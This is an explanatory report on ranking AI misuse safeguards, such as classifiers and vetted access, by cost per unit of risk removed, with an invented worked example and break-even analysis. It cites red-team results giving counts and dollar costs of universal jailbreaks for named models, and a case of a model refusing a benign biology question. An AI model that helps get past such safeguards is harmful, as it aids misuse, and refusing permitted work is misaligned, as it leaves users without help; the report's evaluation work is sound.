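# Rank reversals when AI safeguards are compared by cost-effectiveness under deep uncertainty

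## What is being ranked, and when does a ranking reverse?

Misuse safeguards are measures that an AI developer applies to a model, or to access to it, to stop people from using it to cause serious harm, such as shutting down a power grid or building a biological weapon. Safeguards cost money and get in the way of honest users, so developers and regulators have to choose among them. One natural way to choose comes from health economics, where analysts compare the cost-effectiveness of treatments by dividing what each one costs by the health it adds, and prefer the lowest ratio. The same method ranks AI safeguards by cost per unit of risk removed.

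A safeguard's cost-effectiveness is its cost divided by the risk it removes, and the risk removed is a guess. It depends on how many people try to misuse the model, how skilled they are, how often they get past the safeguard, and where they go when they fail. Nobody knows these things well. If an analyst moves one of them within its plausible range, the safeguard that ranked first may come second. This is a rank reversal, and it matters because a developer who acts on the wrong ranking gets less protection than the same budget could have bought.

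### Two kinds of safeguard and what they cost

The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests AI models, divides misuse safeguards by where they act in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. System safeguards stop people who already have access from getting harmful behaviour out of the model, access safeguards keep dangerous people away from it, and maintenance safeguards keep the others working over time. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) similarly separates detecting misuse from controlling access. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, runs classifiers (smaller programs that check each request and reply), verifies customers' identities, bans repeat offenders, pays for reports of jailbreaks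 (tricks that get round a model's refusals) and patches the holes every 24 hours.

With a filter, the developer judges each request and uses classifiers to block harmful ones, whereas restricted access involves vetting customers before they may use the most dangerous functions. The words of a request often don't settle whether it is harmful, since a penetration tester and a criminal hacker may type the same thing. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) points out that a system that looks only at content will therefore refuse some legitimate requests and let some harmful ones through.

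Developers now use both. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes safeguards that block most cyber work on its general Claude models, alongside three tiers of looser access for vetted security professionals. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) covers Anthropic's own test of the tiers, which ran 50 attempts at simulated multistage cyber operations under each setting. For an ordinary customer, the safeguards blocked all 50 at the first prompt. In the tier for defensive work they blocked 46, and the other four succeeded. In the tier for authorised attack testing they blocked none, and the model completed 34. In that last tier, the classifiers do very little, and nearly all the protection depends on whether the company admitted the right people. OpenAI has also limited GPT-6 Cyber, a model it trained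 to find and exploit software flaws, to vetted customers, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. In *Request Daybreak Access*, the sign-up page for its vetting scheme, OpenAI concedes that identity and use-case checks will not prevent all misuse.

The cost of a safeguard has at least four parts, of which computing is the most visible. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first generation of these filters added 23.7% to computing costs, and the next added about 1%. For a developer with an $8 million annual computing bill, that would be roughly $1.9 million a year for the first generation and $80,000 for the next, so the cost estimates behind a ranking can also become outdated quickly.

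Staff are the second part of the cost, and they add the most to restricted access because somebody has to read the applications. Anthropic aims to answer requests for its defensive tier within days, but reviews for the attack-testing tier may take weeks. Anthropic reviews applicants for the least restricted tier together with the US government.

Safeguards also refuse some honest users. Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff: the more directly a measure limits what a model can do, the more good uses it tends to prevent along with the bad ones. Anthropic put the extra refusals of harmless queries at 0.38% for its first classifiers, and measured a refusal rate of 0.05% for the newer system over a month of real traffic. Those are small percentages of a very large number of requests, and the burden falls unevenly, since a biologist runs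 into a biology filter far more often than a novelist does. Safeguards can also burden honest users without refusing their requests. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes how, for GPT-5.3-Codex, the company routed suspicious requests to a less capable model and offered people it had flagged by mistake a way to regain access through identity checks.

The last part is customers who leave. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes one way this happens. A researcher's colleague asked several models how saponin, a compound that breaks open mammalian cells, works in preparing clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Every other model answered, including four open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), and the colleague, an expert in the method, gave the best of those answers 85%. One of the answers cost five cents. This is only one question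 and one grader, but a laboratory that meets such refusals every week has an obvious alternative in the models that answer.

### What "risk removed" means

Risk here means expected harm, which is the sum of each possible amount of harm multiplied by its probability. An attack with a 1% chance of happening this year and damage of $500 million adds $5 million to the year's expected harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that companies should base their misuse thresholds on expected harm, and Clymer and colleagues define risk in the same way, with annual deaths or financial damage as possible measures.

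*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models expected harm as the product of the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does. The first two multiplied together give the base rate, the number of harmful attempts in a year without the safeguard. Very different combinations of these factors can give the same expected harm. Two hundred attempts a year with a 1% success rate and $5 million of damage per success make $10 million of expected harm, and so do two attempts a year with the same success rate and $500 million of damage per success.

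A safeguard takes away part of that total. For each group of attackers g, let H be the expected annual harm without the safeguard, b the bypass probability (the chance that an attempt gets past the safeguard) and s the substitution (the share of blocked harm that returns because attackers turn to another model or tool). Then:

risk removed = Σ over groups g of H_g × (1 − b_g) × (1 − s_g)

If a group would cause 40 units of harm and has a 0.25 probability of bypassing a safeguard, the safeguard blocks 30 units on average. With a substitution of 0.5, the group causes half of the blocked harm using another tool, so the safeguard prevents 15 units overall.

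The formula assumes that an attempt which gets past the safeguard does as much harm as it would have done without the safeguard, which is probably too pessimistic. Anthropic found that some jailbreaks made the model less capable, lowering its score on a test of PhD-level science from 74% to as low as 32%. The formula also reduces the effort needed for a bypass to a single probability. Clymer and colleagues would instead pay a red team (people who attack a system in order to test it) to get dangerous requests answered, record how long that takes, and compare the time with how long a would-be attacker is willing to keep trying. A bypass probability summarizes that comparison, and it holds only for attackers with the patience and skill assumed in estimating it.

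A developer that watches only its own model will never see substitution, but a regulator who cares about total harm has to count it. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the research organisation's work on AI and biotechnology, describes tests in which open-weight models came close to frontier ability and her team could remove their safeguards easily and cheaply. An attacker blocked by a filter can switch to an open-weight model, as the frustrated biologist can. Some evidently do. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* cites researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike who said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. It also reports that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have scaled back the offensive abilities of their recent models, which would reduce substitution without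 any action by American developers.

### An invented example

The following example is invented. Its numbers are chosen to be easy to compute with, and they describe no real developer.

Without safeguards, misuse of a model causes an expected $10 million of harm a year, or 100 units of $100,000 each. Skilled attackers cause a share h of that harm and novices cause the rest; this split is the attacker mix. The developer can buy only one of two safeguards and will pay up to $100,000 per unit of risk removed, or $1 per dollar of expected harm avoided. Substitution is initially zero.

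- The filter costs $2 million a year. Of novice attempts 10% get past it, and of skilled attempts 80%.
- Restricted access costs $3 million a year. Of attempts by either group, 35% get past it.

Novices cause 100 × (1 − h) units of harm and skilled attackers cause 100 × h units. The filter stops 90% of the novices' harm and 20% of the skilled attackers' harm, so it removes 90 × (1 − h) + 20 × h = 90 − 70h units. Restricted access stops 65% of all harm, so it removes 65 units whatever the value of h.

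Cost per unit is a safeguard's annual cost divided by the units of harm it removes. If skilled attackers cause 20% of the harm, the filter removes 76 units and looks like the obvious purchase, but if they cause 80%, it removes only 34.

| | Novice-heavy case (h = 0.2) | Skilled-heavy case (h = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk removed by the filter | 76 units | 34 units |
| Cost per unit, filter | $26,316 | $58,824 |
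| Risk removed by restricted access | 65 units | 65 units |
| Cost per unit, restricted access | $46,154 | $46,154 |

So the ranking reverses, with the filter first in the novice-heavy case and second in the skilled-heavy case. The filter's price and quality are the same in both cases, and only the mix of attackers differs. At a break-even value of h somewhere between the two mixes, the safeguards cost the same per unit. Every figure in the table is well under $100,000 a unit, so either safeguard is worth buying on its own in both cases, and the uncertainty affects only which one to buy.

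A decision-maker can also compare safeguards by net benefit, which is the units of risk removed times what the decision-maker will pay per unit, minus the cost. For the filter in the novice-heavy case, this is 76 × $100,000 − $2 million, or $5.6 million a year. Net benefit and cost per unit rank the safeguards in the same order in both cases here, though the two measures can disagree in other cases.

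### What counts as a reversal

Changing the model can reverse the ranking, just as changing h from one plausible value, 0.2, to another, 0.8, does. Clymer and colleagues' safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, rests partly on the claim that the AI assistant adds risk only by helping novices, whom they define as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An analyst who carried that assumption over to the example would leave out skilled attackers, on whom the ranking depends, and would put the filter first.

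A ranking can also reverse when the decision rule changes but the evidence doesn't. In climate policy, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026) compares two rules using 100 versions of the models that economists use to weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. Giving every version equal probability and maximising the expected outcome led to full decarbonisation nearly thirty years later than choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the ideal.

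"Rank reversal" has an older meaning in multi-criteria decision analysis, where analysts score options on several criteria and combine the scores using weights. There it usually means that adding or dropping an option changes the order of the others, although the literature also counts some reversals caused by a change of method. Belton and Gear noticed the problem in 1983, when adding a copy of an existing option changed which option won.

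Suppose an analyst scores each of the example's safeguards by the percentage of attempts it stops, gives novice attempts a weight of 0.65 and skilled attempts 0.35, and divides each score by the total for that criterion, as some of these methods require. The filter scores 90 on novice attempts and 20 on skilled ones, while restricted access scores 65 on both, so restricted access ranks first, 0.54 to 0.46. The analyst then adds a third measure that stops every skilled attempt and no novice ones. It ranks last, with 0.19, but its score of 100 raises the total for skilled attempts. This shrinks the lead that restricted access had on that criterion, and the filter now ranks first, 0.42 to 0.40.

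When the developer buys only one safeguard, adding a third option cannot reverse the order of the first two by cost per unit, because each safeguard's figure depends only on its own cost and effect. The third option might still beat both. A reversal in this ranking means that somebody has changed an input, the model or the rule, and people can identify the change and debate whether it was reasonable.

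### The two cases and the probability between them

Let q be the probability that the skilled-heavy case is true, which is 0.4 unless stated otherwise. The filter then removes an expected 0.6 × 76 + 0.4 × 34 = 59.2 units of risk. Given a value for q, the example is an ordinary decision under risk, like those insurers make every day.

The value of q is hard to estimate. Rennels and colleagues use an established definition of deep uncertainty, in which the parties to a decision do not know, or do not widely agree on, the model of the system or its inputs. An insurer setting a premium for house fires has records of many fires. Someone estimating what share of AI-assisted harm will come from skilled attackers next year has a few incidents, some laboratory tests and an opinion, and opinions differ. The value 0.4 is one such opinion, used to make the calculation possible.

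Published evidence does little to narrow the uncertainty about h. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the limited evidence on how well safeguards work in real use a key challenge for policymakers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* finds no uniform pattern across its nine cyber risk models in whether AI helps weak or strong attackers more, which is close to what h depends on. It also advises against using the models' exact numbers to make decisions yet.

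## How well are the inputs to a ranking known?

A ranking needs estimates of expected harm, bypass, substitution and cost. A developer can find much of the cost in its own accounts, but the other inputs concern people who hide what they do and attacks that may not have happened yet.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes evidence on AI risks as "slow to emerge and difficult to assess". Even for familiar kinds of misuse, such as AI-generated scams, it finds little systematic data on how common or severe the harm is. Analysts therefore ask experts for estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) borrows this practice from nuclear power, where engineers question specialists about accidents too rare to count. The same lack of data makes it hard to check whether the specialists are right. Biological weapons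 are a partial exception, because the absence of attacks in recent years limits how high any estimate of their frequency can be.

### Attackers, attempts and damage

Some of the most detailed public estimates come from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published in December 2025 by SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management. Its researchers wrote nine scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, target and method, ranging from amateurs who send fraudulent emails to state hackers who steal secrets. For each scenario, they estimated the four factors that multiply to give expected harm: attackers, attempts, success probability and damage. They started with a baseline in which AI gives attackers no real help, then estimated the uplift, meaning how much each factor changes when attackers have an AI system of a given ability.

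The baseline for one scenario, in which criminals lock the files of a small or medium-sized firm and demand a ransom, shows how such numbers are estimated. The attackers are groups of about ten people, and nobody has a list of them, so the researchers estimate how many there are. They assume that three large ransomware operators have 150 affiliates each and five others have 50 each, for a total of 700, and that about 200 of these are ten-person groups. They then assume that 40% of the groups target firms of the right size, that 40% of those both lock and steal files, and that 29% of the remainder break in by the route in the scenario, which leaves about 10 groups.

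The researchers vary the fractions to get a low estimate of 1 and a high estimate of 40. They keep the 700 fixed, so the range leaves out any error in the number the chain starts from.

The number of attempts is no better known. The researchers estimate 150 a year from how much work ten people can do, 350 from records of past successes, and 400 from how often a gang needs to get paid to stay together. They settle on 200, with a range of 75 to 500. They also found a published count of 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, which would mean about 160,000 per criminal. That source presumably counts every scan or email as an attempt. A base rate can therefore be wrong by a factor of thousands if it comes from one source and the success probability comes from another that defines an attempt differently.

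The scenario's most likely values are 2,000 attempts a year and a 6.4% success rate. Each success costs $650,000 for recovery plus an average of $165,000 in ransom, for a total of about $104 million a year. This estimate is rough because the distributions are skewed, and the researchers themselves combine them by random sampling.

Expected annual harm is much more uncertain than most of the factors used to calculate it. If the four factors vary independently and their ranges are roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the 5th and 95th percentiles of expected annual harm differ by a factor of about 160. Even if the exact number of groups were known, they would still differ by a factor of about 34.

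In the running example, skilled attackers cause 20% of the harm in the novice-heavy case and 80% in the skilled-heavy case. The ratio of skilled to novice harm is therefore 1/4 in the first case and 4 in the second, a sixteenfold difference. That is small compared with a 160-fold range for a single scenario. Unless the errors in the two groups' estimates move together, estimates of this quality are too imprecise to distinguish the two cases.

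### Human experts and simulated ones

SaferAI's estimates of uplift depend even more on judgement. The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to estimate the ransomware scenario. Each gave a best guess and a plausible range for ten parameters at five levels of AI ability, discussed the answers with the others in an online workshop, and then answered again. This modified Delphi method takes weeks or months and produces 50 estimates per person for one scenario.

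The researchers did not have the resources to do that for all nine scenarios. For the other eight, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, answer in the role of five different specialists, such as a malware analyst or a former intelligence analyst. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

To test the simulation, the researchers also ran it on the ransomware scenario and compared its estimates with those of the nine experts. The simulated probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Simulated quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps also multiply, so the experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated one.

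The researchers conclude that the simulated results may be systematically too low. Mixing the two methods would be worse for ranking safeguards than a uniform error. An analyst who used human estimates for ransomware gangs and simulated ones for state hackers would shift the attacker mix towards the gangs only because the methods differ.

Oddly, AI appeared to lower expected harm in two of the simulation's scenarios. The researchers think this is partly because the simulated experts reasonably expected immature AI tools to hinder a skilled attacker. But the simulated experts also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, and cutting off a long upper tail lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same.

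The human experts' estimates also had problems. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without having taken the baseline into account. Another gave the same answer at every level of AI ability. Experts should probably give wider ranges when they disagree with everyone else, and the researchers measured how far each of the nine did so. The correlation between disagreement and range width varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across the experts, with an average of 0.38, so some were much better than others at judging how uncertain to be.

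The researchers found that all four factors contribute similarly to the uncertainty in the total, so measuring only one would not remove most of it. They used Borgonovo's delta index, which measures how much the distribution of the total changes once the value of a single factor is known. Whether any factor is worth measuring depends on the choice the developer faces.

The researchers set the "current" level of AI ability by the best results available in October 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed 55% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and an OpenAI system had completed 12.5% of those in BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. The researchers also made estimates for an AI that solves the hardest tasks in both sets. For that AI, expected harm rose again and the human experts' uncertainty became more heavy-tailed.

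The other limit is that the study leaves out safeguards by assuming attackers have full use of the AI system. The researchers made this assumption because even the leading models could still be jailbroken, and they propose adding the probability of getting access once safeguards improve. They warn against using the exact numbers but think the results can help compare risks with one another. A ranking needs only such comparisons, but errors by the simulated experts would do the most damage to comparisons between attacker groups.

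### How much AI helps a novice

A randomized trial can measure uplift directly. Hong and colleagues ran one in the summer of 2025 and published it in February 2026. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Some participants could use AI models and the internet, while the others had only the internet. All the core tasks were completed by 5.2% of the group with AI (about four people) and 6.6% of the group without it (about five people).

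The result on the full set of tasks is largely inconclusive because there were so few successes. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So the data are compatible with anything from AI reducing a novice's chances by about a quarter to AI multiplying them by about 2.6.

This range is far narrower than the one for the number of ransomware gangs, and it comes from watching people do the work instead of asking experts about it. However, the trial covers only mid-2025 models, its participants did not intend harm, and it provides no evidence about skilled attackers. If later models help novices more, the expected harm from novices rises, but only a comparable trial of skilled people would show whether the expected harm from skilled attackers rises as much.

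### Getting past a safeguard

How easily a safeguard can be bypassed is easier to test than how many attackers there are, since researchers can attack the safeguard themselves. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested four companies' flagship models in the week of 13 July 2026. They used 1,000 attacks assembled at random from mostly public techniques and 500 assembled by experts. They call a jailbreak universal if it works more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

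| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

For the two models on which every attack failed, the researchers could calculate only a minimum cost, which they used to estimate that the difference between models is more than a hundredfold. Even if 1,000 independent random attacks all fail, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.3%, and a patient attacker can make more than 1,000 attempts. The researchers also left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, and they state that passing the test does not guarantee security.

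Skill made a large difference. Against Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 1.8% and 46%. These are shares of attacks that work, so the Grok figures aren't directly comparable to the filter's bypass probabilities in the running example, although they are close to them (10% for novices and 80% for skilled attackers). A bypass probability is the share of harmful attempts that get through, and one working jailbreak may be enough for all of an attacker's attempts.

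To turn a dollar cost into a bypass probability, an analyst has to know what attackers are willing to spend. Almost anyone can afford $58, so the weakest model's bypass probability should be close to one for novices with a comparable toolkit. The test doesn't establish an upper limit on the cost of bypassing the two strongest models. Clymer and colleagues make a similar comparison using time, which requires a guess about attackers' patience instead of their budgets.

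Safeguards also differ by subject and change with each release. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of universal jailbreaks that experts found for biology fell from 10 to none, while the numbers for other subjects stayed about the same or rose. A bypass probability estimated for one subject and version may therefore be inaccurate for others.

More encouragingly, Timm and colleagues report that other methods of estimating the cost change the dollar amounts but not the order of the models. A ranking can therefore be more reliable than the estimates behind it, at least when the items differ as much as these models do.

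### Where blocked attackers go

The same test is also relevant to substitution. An attacker who fails against the best-defended model can switch to a rival's, and breaking that one may cost less than a restaurant dinner. A developer therefore cannot work out how much substitution to expect without knowing how good its competitors' safeguards are. If companies with weaker safeguards improve them, everyone else's become more valuable.

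Open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove, add a route that no company can close. Their capability is usually measured by how many months they trail the best closed models. In late 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, put the average lag at about three months on its index of general ability. In December 2025, the AI Security Institute put it at four to eight months. Both figures describe general ability, so the lag for a particular dangerous skill could be shorter or longer.

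A simple case shows how much the length of the lag matters, although a lag in months is not itself a substitution rate. Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous new ability on 1 January, an open-weight model gains it some months later, and all blocked attackers then switch to the open-weight model at once. If attempts are spread evenly over the year, 75% of the blocked harm returns within the year when the lag is three months, and 33% returns when it is eight months.

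In the running example, restricted access removes 65 units when substitution is zero. It would remove about 16 units with the three-month lag, at roughly $185,000 per unit, and about 43 with the eight-month lag, at roughly $69,000 per unit. The developer's limit is $100,000 per unit, so restricted access is worth buying on the longer published estimate of the lag but not on the shorter one.

Assuming that all attackers switch at once overstates the switching, because some will give up or never learn that an alternative exists. No published study seems to have counted how many. An analyst can measure the lag to within a few months, but still has to guess what share of attackers will switch.

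### What safeguards cost

Costs are the best-measured input. Anthropic measured the computing costs of its two generations of classifiers by running them, and measured their refusal rates on large samples of traffic. An analyst can treat figures like these as accurate to within a few percent if they describe the version now in use. Using the first generation's computing cost after the upgrade would overstate the current computing cost more than twentyfold.

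Costs outside the computing budget are harder to estimate. Even a precise refusal rate doesn't measure the loss to the user from each refusal, or to the developer if a customer leaves. For restricted access, Anthropic has published how long it takes to review applicants, but that is a poor guide to what it spends on the reviews. The cost of restricted access is therefore more uncertain than the cost of the filter. The uncertainty is probably a factor of two or three rather than a hundred, because a company knows how many reviewers it employs.

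### Percentages and orders of magnitude

The table below compares the published ranges. The figures for attackers all come from the baseline of SaferAI's ransomware scenario, and the spread is the high value divided by the low one.

| Input | Source of the estimate | Range | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker groups | Expert judgement | 1 to 40 | 40-fold |
| Attempts per group per year | Expert judgement | 75 to 500 | 7-fold |
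| Probability that an attempt succeeds | Expert judgement on nine steps | Varies by step | about 12-fold |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | Industry surveys and judgement | $0.3 million to $1.5 million | 5-fold |
| Uplift to novices on a laboratory task | One randomized trial | 0.74 to 2.62 times | 3.5-fold |
| Cost of finding a universal jailbreak | Tests of four models | $58 upwards | over 100-fold |
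| Lag of open-weight models | Benchmark comparisons | 3 to 8 months | 2.7-fold |

Costs that a developer measures on its own systems are uncertain by some percentage. Most of the other inputs are uncertain several-fold, and the number of attackers and the difficulty of bypassing a safeguard are uncertain by one or two orders of magnitude. Damage per attack might be as uncertain as those two, since the range in the table covers ordinary attacks on small and medium-sized firms and leaves out rare, very large losses.

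Even a small error in a probability can matter, and it matters most where a safeguard is weakest. Suppose the estimated bypass probability could be wrong by six percentage points in either direction. If the estimate for novices is 10%, the filter could block anywhere from 84% to 96% of their harm, which hardly changes the cost per unit of harm blocked. If the estimate for skilled attackers is 80%, the filter could block anywhere from 14% to 26% of their harm, so it might remove nearly twice as much at one end of the range as at the other.

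One possible remedy is to ask many more experts. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues took 272 experts through three rounds of a Delphi study in late 2025. The experts estimated how likely each of 24 kinds of AI risk was to cause harm of various sizes within five years. If companies and governments carry on as they are, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks.

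The panel's averages are fairly precise, but they measure opinion, and the researchers warn that these estimates are not calibrated to real frequencies. Dangerous AI capabilities ranked highest, with a 21.5% chance of catastrophe (95% interval 16.9% to 26.4%). Competitive pressure between developers had a 16.6% chance (12.0% to 21.6%). The two tied on average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The researchers note that small changes to the definitions of severity could move individual risks across the 10% line.

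Saeri and colleagues also asked experts about mitigation. With "pragmatic mitigations" in place, five risks, including weapons and cyberattacks, stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed above 5%. But the experts judged these mitigations as a single package. Their answers rank the risks and include no estimate of what a filter or a vetting scheme would achieve on its own, or of what either would cost.

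## Which uncertainties reverse the order, and which cancel?

An input can change how two safeguards rank by cost per unit only if it affects one more than the other. Some of the inputs that analysts know least about affect both equally and so cannot change the order, while modest errors in other inputs can reverse it.

### Factors that both safeguards share

Suppose the base rate in the running example is ten times lower than the developer thought, so that misuse causes 10 units of harm a year instead of 100. In the novice-heavy case, the filter now removes 7.6 units at $263,158 each, and restricted access removes 6.5 units at $461,538 each. The developer will pay at most $100,000 per unit, so neither is still worth buying. But the filter still ranks first, and restricted access still costs 1.75 times as much per unit.

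If two safeguards cost C₁ and C₂ and remove kE₁ and kE₂ units of risk, where k is a factor common to both, the ratio of their costs per unit is:

(C₁ / kE₁) ÷ (C₂ / kE₂) = (C₁ × E₂) / (C₂ × E₁)

The factor k cancels. Errors in estimating damage per attack also cancel if they are proportionally the same for every kind of attacker. Substitution cancels if the same share of blocked harm returns regardless of who was blocked. With a uniform substitution of 50%, the filter costs $52,632 per unit in the novice-heavy case and restricted access costs $92,308, so the filter still ranks ahead of restricted access.

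A factor cancels in this way only if it scales the harm from both groups of attackers. If there are ten times as many ransomware gangs as an analyst assumed, harm from skilled attackers rises but harm from novices does not, so the error changes the attacker mix. Even a shared factor cancels only when safeguards are compared by cost per unit. Net benefit subtracts a cost that the shared factor does not scale, so a change in the base rate can sometimes alter an order by net benefit.

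### Drawing a shared input once

Analysts often handle uncertain inputs by simulation. They draw a random value for each input from its plausible range, calculate the result, and repeat this thousands of times. If they mishandle an input the safeguards share, the ranking will look far more uncertain than it is.

Suppose safeguard A removes 1.5 times as much risk per dollar as safeguard B at the median. The risk each one removes is the expected harm without safeguards, a baseline they share, multiplied by the safeguard's own effect. The natural log of the baseline has a standard deviation of 1.5, so the baseline's 95th percentile is about 140 times its 5th, close to the 160-fold range for SaferAI's ransomware scenario. The natural log of each safeguard's own effect has a standard deviation of 0.3, so the effect varies about 2.7-fold between the same percentiles.

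The baseline cancels if the analyst draws it once in each round and uses it for both safeguards. Only the two effects can then change the order. The difference between their logarithms has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √2, or 0.42, and A's median lead on the same scale is ln 1.5, or 0.41. That lead is 0.96 standard deviations, so A ranks first in 83% of rounds.

If the analyst instead draws the baseline separately for each safeguard, the difference has a standard deviation of √(2 × (1.5² + 0.3²)), or 2.16, and A's lead shrinks to 0.19 standard deviations. A ranks higher in 57% of draws, which looks only slightly better than chance.

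This mistake is easy to make. Two teams might each model one safeguard, drawing the number of attackers independently, and a manager might then compare the outputs line by line. Many of those lines would compare A with few attackers to B with many, even though both safeguards would face the same number in reality. Running more draws doesn't help, because the estimate only converges more closely on 57%.

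The remedy is to use the same random draws of every shared input for every option, a technique called common random numbers. It is usually used to save computing time, since the difference between two options is less noisy when both are evaluated under the same conditions. In this example, it cuts the variance of the log difference by a factor of 26, so the analyst needs about one twenty-sixth as many draws to estimate the average difference with the same precision. Sharing the draws also changes the estimate of how often A wins, not just its precision.

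Inputs can be partly shared. The filter mostly stops novices and restricted access stops both groups, so they depend on overlapping but different estimates of harm. If the two baselines have a correlation of 0.9 on the log scale, A wins in about 70% of draws, well short of 83%, because the baselines' variance is so large that even a tenth of it exceeds the uncertainty about the safeguards' own effects.

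### Break-even values

For each input that doesn't cancel, an analyst can use break-even analysis to find how far it would have to move before the order changes. This is useful because people who can't agree on an input's value may still agree on whether it is above or below the break-even point.

Take the attacker mix. The filter costs $2 million and removes 90 − 70h units, while restricted access costs $3 million and removes 65. They cost the same per unit when:

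2 / (90 − 70h) = 3 / 65

The two safeguards cost the same, $46,154 per unit, when h = 2/3. The filter ranks first if skilled attackers cause less than two-thirds of the harm, and restricted access ranks first if they cause more.

The safeguards break even when skilled attackers cause twice as much harm as novices. In the novice-heavy case, skilled attackers cause a quarter as much harm as novices, so the order is wrong only if the analyst has underestimated the ratio of skilled to novice harm by more than a factor of eight. In the skilled-heavy case, they cause four times as much, so the order is wrong if the analyst has overestimated the ratio by more than a factor of two. Neither error would be surprising given how uncertain published estimates of expected harm are, but the twofold error is much more likely.

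The table below gives the break-even value of each input in the example when the others stay fixed.

| Input | Value in the example | Novice-heavy case: filter loses first place if | Skilled-heavy case: restricted access loses first place if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers' share of harm | 20% or 80% | above 67% | below 67% |
| Novices' bypass of the filter | 10% | above 51% | never |
| Skilled attackers' bypass of the filter | 80% | never | below 68% |
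| Bypass of restricted access | 35% | never | above 49% |
| Annual cost of the filter | $2 million | above $3.51 million | below $1.57 million |
| Annual cost of restricted access | $3 million | below $1.71 million | above $3.82 million |

The filter's lead in the novice-heavy case is hard to overturn. Even a vetting scheme that nobody got past would cost $30,000 per unit, against the filter's $26,316. The most likely threat to the lead is that novices learn to bypass the filter. One skilled person can publish a working jailbreak and thousands of novices can copy it, so a filter that stopped 90% of them last month may stop far fewer this month. The FAR.AI tests suggest that this danger is real for the weakest model they covered but much smaller for the two strongest.

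Restricted access has a weaker lead in the skilled-heavy case. It falls to second if it costs 27% more than planned, and vetting costs are probably uncertain by a factor of two or three. It also falls to second if the filter stops 32% of skilled attempts instead of 20%.

The table changes one input at a time, but smaller changes to several inputs can together reverse the ranking. If skilled attackers get past the filter 74% of the time and restricted access costs $3.4 million, neither input crosses its own break-even value. Together, though, they put the filter first in the skilled-heavy case, at $51,546 per unit against $52,308 for restricted access. So when inputs are close to their break-even values, checking them one at a time doesn't show that the ranking is safe.

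### Uneven substitution

Substitution reverses the order only when one group of attackers switches tools much more readily than the other. In the novice-heavy case, the filter blocks 72 units of novice harm and 4 of skilled harm, while restricted access blocks 52 and 13. Suppose 90% of the blocked novice harm returns through other tools, but only 10% of the blocked skilled harm does. The filter then removes 10.8 units (7.2 + 3.6) at $185,185 per unit, and restricted access removes 16.9 (5.2 + 11.7) at $177,515 per unit, so restricted access now ranks first.

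If the pattern is reversed, so that 10% of novice harm and 90% of skilled harm return, the filter costs $30,675 per unit and restricted access costs $62,370. Restricted access then costs 2.03 times as much as the filter, up from 1.75 times.

Both results follow from the break-even for the attacker mix. Uneven substitution changes the mix of harm that a safeguard can prevent. The new ratio of skilled to novice harm is the old ratio times the share of blocked skilled harm that stays blocked, divided by the same share for novice harm. The order changes when this ratio crosses 2. In the first pattern, it rises from 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 2.25, just above 2.

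This also shows that the reversal in the novice-heavy case has little practical importance. It occurs only if more than 87.5% of blocked novice harm returns, and restricted access then costs at least $153,846 per unit. A developer with a limit of $100,000 per unit would buy neither safeguard.

In the skilled-heavy case, substitution can change what the developer should buy. The ratio starts at 4, so the filter ranks first if the share of blocked harm that stays blocked is less than half as large for skilled attackers as for novices. If only skilled attackers switch in the earlier calculation about the lag of open-weight models, the filter ranks first when the lag is shorter than six months.

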